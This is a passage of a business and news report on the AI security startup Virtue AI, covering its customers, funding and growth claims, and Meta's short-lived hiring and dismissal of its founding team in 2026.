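Virtue AI's numbers for AgentSuite and Agent ForgingGround are also hard to interpret. In January the company advertised more than 100 attack strategies for agents, and in March more than 1,000 red-teaming algorithms. Reports of the January launch differ on whether there were over 30 or over 50 simulated settings. The company may have been counting different things, or counting combinations of attacks separately. A customer would learn more from how often the attacks succeed against well-defended agents than from these counts.

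### Who the customers were

Four organizations confirmed a relationship with Virtue AI themselves. The evidence for the others comes from the company, its partners or the press:

| Organization | Who names it | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Uber | Worked with Virtue AI on content guardrails |
| Glean | Glean | A "collaboration" on security |
| Together AI | Together AI | Offered VirtueGuard to its own customers |
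| ServiceNow | ServiceNow | Uses VirtueGuard-Text-Lite in a named product |
| Anthropic, NVIDIA | Virtue AI, Together AI | Named as users, without details |
| OpenAI | Virtue AI | Named as a user, without details |
| Microsoft, Google DeepMind | Virtue AI | On the January 2026 customer list only |
| Zoom, Salesforce | Virtue AI | On the March 2026 customer list |

ServiceNow's model card is the best evidence here because it names the exact model and its function, and companies write such cards to tell their customers what is in a product. Customer quotations in a press release are closer to advertising. The card does not show how well VirtueGuard performed or how much ServiceNow paid.

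Together AI's role as a seller seems to have shrunk. Its page for VirtueGuard Text Lite now carries a notice that the model is not available on the company's serverless service, where developers pay by use without reserving hardware. Together AI gives no reason there and advises developers to pick a supported alternative. The page still advertises "89% F1 accuracy", although F1 and accuracy are different measures.

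The AI labs are the most impressive names, but their dealings with Virtue AI are the least clear. The phrase Virtue AI used in March, "trusted by", could mean anything from a large contract to a short trial. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Virtue AI had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and NIST, the US government's standards institute, but does not describe the work. It probably involved testing models, since Leiphone writes that Virtue AI helped leading labs evaluate the safety of models and agents. Leiphone also lists Meta as an earlier customer.

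Leiphone says there is also demand from banks and insurers because they are closely regulated and hold a lot of sensitive data. It says the measures Virtue AI used to judge its products included attacks blocked, false alarms, delay and time saved before launch. These are the right things to measure, but published results from even one named customer would have been more useful to buyers than the list of logos.

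### Growth and the use of the money

Virtue AI's only growth figure for the period is "600% year-over-year growth", from the mid-2026 leadership release. The release does not specify the starting point or whether the figure refers to revenue, customers or something else. If it refers to sales, this sevenfold increase could mean going from $200,000 to $1.4 million, or from $2 million to $14 million. The release also dates the Series A to 2024, although the company announced it in April 2025.

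Virtue AI does not appear to have published its revenue or a later headcount, so it is unclear whether it reached the 50 or so employees that Li had planned for the end of 2025. Its senior hires included Daniel Le, previously finance chief at the software company dbt Labs, who joined in the same role in early 2026, and Sohaib Shaikh, who came from C3 AI as head of sales in April 2026. These hires suggest that the company expected to sell to many large customers.

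No public accounts show how Virtue AI spent the $30 million. The product launches and the two senior hires are documented, and they fit the plans the company announced with the funding. Because the startup is so young, it is safe to infer that the investors' money paid for them. Most of the money probably went on salaries and much of the rest on computing, since training guardrail models and running automated attacks both need a lot of computing power.

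By April 2026 Virtue AI advertised something for chatbots, codebases, agents and models, so it met Li's goal for coverage on the modest reading.

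## Meta hires the team and lets it go, June to October 2026

On 25 June 2026 Axios reported, citing an internal Meta post, that Bo Li, Dawn Song, Sanmi Koyejo and other Virtue AI staff were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds Meta's most advanced AI. The terms remained private, and it is unclear how many people moved.

Song became vice president of AI research. She and Li reported to Nat Friedman, an executive at the lab whom 机器之心 calls its head. Koyejo reported to Rob Fergus, who runs FAIR, Meta's fundamental research group. Four days after the hiring, *Meta's new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone* (Chow, 2026) and *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026) overstated Song's position by calling her Meta's research "chief" in their headlines. Friedman was above her, and Fergus ran his own research group.

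In the internal post, Meta said it was shipping AI to billions of people and building more capable agents, so "keeping those systems safe, reliable, and trustworthy is foundational". Meta had another reason at the time, because Anthropic had just released its latest models and then pulled them back, and AI companies were wondering which models the White House might target next. 机器之心 adds that Meta wanted to keep releasing open models, and so had to convince regulators that its models could resist misuse. This is hard to do with guardrails like those Virtue AI sold, because anyone who downloads an open model can run it without them.

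Axios did not name the fourth founder, Carlos Guestrin, among the hires. He had become director of the Stanford AI Lab in 2025. It is unclear whether he remained Virtue AI's chief scientist after June 2026.

### How a team hire differs from an acquisition

Axios described the deal as the latest case of a large company hiring a team instead of buying a whole startup. Meta had done the same in March with the founders and team of Dreamer, a startup that helped people build AI agents.

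In an acquisition, the buyer purchases the startup's shares and takes on its assets and liabilities. In a team hire, the large company signs employment contracts with some of the startup's people. The startup still exists and keeps its cash, software and customer contracts, but it may have lost the people who made them valuable.

| | Acquisition | Team hire |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | The buyer pays them for their shares | They keep their shares, and get money only if the deal includes a payment to the startup or its shareholders |
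| Customers | The buyer takes over the contracts and decides whether to keep the product | The startup still owes them the service, with fewer people to provide it |
| Remaining staff | They usually get a new employer or lose their jobs | They keep their employer, but their shares may be worth less |

Investors can be much worse off if a buyer hires a startup's founders than if it buys the company. Suppose investors have put $30 million into a startup, own 40% of it (an illustrative figure) and have the usual right to get their money back first in a sale. If a buyer pays $50 million for the company, the investors can take $30 million instead of the $20 million that 40% would bring, and the founders and staff share the rest. If the buyer hires the founders and pays the startup nothing, there is no sale and the investors get nothing. They still own 40% of the company, but it will probably be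 worth less, while the founders have new salaries and perhaps shares in their new employer.

Large companies therefore often add something for the startup's shareholders, such as a fee to license its software or an investment in the company. In its 2025 deal with Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, Meta bought a large stake and hired the chief executive. His interim replacement, Jason Droege, told staff and customers that the deal "rewards many of the people who helped build Scale", according to Newsio (2025). No such payment is public for Virtue AI, though the undisclosed terms could have included one.

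Droege also had to reassure customers. Scale AI had worked for OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, all of them Meta's rivals, and Droege promised that the company would stay independent and "model agnostic". The problem was more serious for Virtue AI, which had listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as customers. A company that tests models for weaknesses may learn exactly how to break them, and some of the people with that knowledge were now going to work for a competitor. They presumably still had to keep customers' secrets, but a lab might reasonably have hesitated to share any more with Virtue AI.

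For comparison, Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus, a Singapore-based company that sells a general-purpose AI agent. The Wall Street Journal put the price at more than $2 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Manus told customers that its "top priority" was to avoid disrupting their service, and that it would keep selling subscriptions through its own app and website. Meta had a direct interest in that promise because it was buying the business, but it had no such interest in Virtue AI's products if it wanted only the team.

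### The team's account of the decision

Leiphone published a long account of the deal on 14 July, written largely from the team's side. It follows Li's thinking closely and presents the move as the next step in her career. Even its description of what Meta wanted may have come from the people Meta hired.

According to Leiphone, Meta began as a customer of Virtue AI. It was hard to win over because it had its own model, product and security teams and little need for a supplier with a single tool. After using Virtue AI's products for a while, Meta became interested in the people who had built them. Other companies, which Leiphone does not name, had also expressed interest in an acquisition.

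Meta's plans for personal agents were the deciding factor. The agents would learn a user's preferences and act on their behalf, perhaps with access to their email, calendar and files. A security system for such an agent has to establish whose instructions the agent is following, whether it has permission to act and when it should ask first, and has to trace what it did. Virtue AI had been working on much the same problems for businesses, and Meta offered a chance to apply that work to products with billions of users.

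The team had worries about joining Meta. They wanted to keep their research freedom and stay together, and they considered what would happen to the products and existing customers. Most of all, they wondered whether they could influence Meta's central systems or would end up on the margins.

Some of these worries were well founded from the start. Koyejo joined a different part of the organization from Li and Song, so the three founders were not a single team under one manager. Meta also hired the company's chief executive and some of her staff, which was bound to leave customers wondering who would maintain the products.

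Leiphone calls the deal an acquisition (收购) in its headline, but says in the text that it was closer to the team purchases common in Silicon Valley, so it disagrees with Axios less than it seems to. Neither Meta nor Virtue AI appears to have announced a sale of the company, and Virtue AI's subsequent actions are good evidence that there wasn't one.

### Virtue AI without its founders

By early August 2026, Virtue AI had named Sohaib Shaikh chief executive. *Virtue AI announces leadership transition to drive its mission forward* said that Daniel Le would continue as chief financial and operating officer. Li and Koyejo were leaving. The announcement still described Walden Catalyst and Lightspeed as the company's lead investors. If Meta had bought Virtue AI outright, those investors would no longer have owned shares in it, and the company would have had less reason to present itself as an independent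 business with its own chief executive.

The announcement does not mention Meta, Song or Guestrin. Song may have been left out only because her known role was on the board, so she had no executive job to leave. If she had kept that seat, a Meta vice president would have been helping to oversee a supplier to Meta's competitors, an awkward arrangement that the company would have wanted to explain. She therefore probably gave it up, but there is no public confirmation.

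Shaikh, previously head of sales, and Le had both joined the company only that year. Both knew how to sell and run business software, but neither had helped found the company or produce the research that had attracted its investors. They were a sensible choice for a company that already had products and needed to keep its customers, but a less obvious one for keeping ahead of new attacks, which requires researchers. Neither Meta nor Virtue AI said how many researchers had left, so it is unknown how many remained.

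The products were still on sale. The announcement promoted the tools for testing and guarding agents, along with Shadow AI, a product launched in 2026 that finds and monitors the AI systems in use inside a business, which staff often adopt without telling the security department. Shaikh argued that businesses were "deploying autonomous agents faster than they can secure them", essentially the same argument the investors had made in April 2025. He did not say what would happen to existing contracts.

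### The parting

On 2 October 2026, Gold reported in Semafor that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, attributed the decision to clashing work styles. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," he said. He added that Meta Superintelligence Labs was still focused on AI safety, alignment and frontier risk, meaning the dangers of the most capable models.

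Gold writes that Meta let the employees go four months after they joined in June. Axios had reported the hiring only 99 days earlier, so four months is right only if they started at the very beginning of June, before the news came out. The Korean article *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026) gives the period as just over three months, which fits the Axios report better.

It is unclear which founders Meta let go. Stone's statement concerned the people hired from Virtue AI as a group, so it probably covered Li, Song and Koyejo. 전 names all three as June hires but does not say whether each lost their job, and it includes no reply from any of them. None of the three appears to have publicly explained what happened.

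The only explanation therefore comes from Meta, and it is vague. "Work styles" could refer to a difference in pace between academics and product engineers, an argument over who had the final say on a launch, or personal dislike. It could also be a polite description of a disagreement about safety. There is no evidence for any of these. The short time makes it less likely that Meta was judging the team's research, since three months is barely enough to start a serious project in a new company.

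Meta released a new family of open models and an AI assistant, Muse, by early September, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). Tulloch had delayed his departure until after the launch. The people from Virtue AI had joined Meta to make products of this kind safe, but it isn't known how much they contributed to Muse or whether the launch was related to Meta's decision to end the arrangement.

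Gold interprets the departures as a sign that Meta was still working out its approach to AI safety, at a time of new calls for regulation in Washington. Gold also notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted AI developers to set their own pace rather than have regulators set it. Losing a group of well-known safety researchers did not help Meta argue that companies can be trusted to police themselves. But the departures alone do not show that Meta was cutting back on safety, because it has other people working on the subject and Stone said the work would go on.

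The failure probably cost Meta less than a failed acquisition would have, since it did not have to close or resell a business. Virtue AI could not reverse the deal as easily, because it had already replaced its chief executive and reorganized under new managers by the time its former staff became available again. There is no sign that any of them went back.

### What is known since October

Virtue AI was still in business under Shaikh and Le in early August, the date of the latest good evidence. Nothing that came to light from October to early December 2026 shows that it has closed, found a buyer or raised more money, but a small private company can do any of these without announcing it. It is also unclear whether the main customers renewed their contracts, or whether Meta remained a customer after hiring the team.

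The founders all had university careers to fall back on. In October, Song was still described as a Berkeley professor and co-director of its Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence. Li and Koyejo do not seem to have announced new jobs. No public record shows whether Meta paid Virtue AI's investors in June, or whether the early end of the arrangement changed what Meta owed to them or to the people it had hired.
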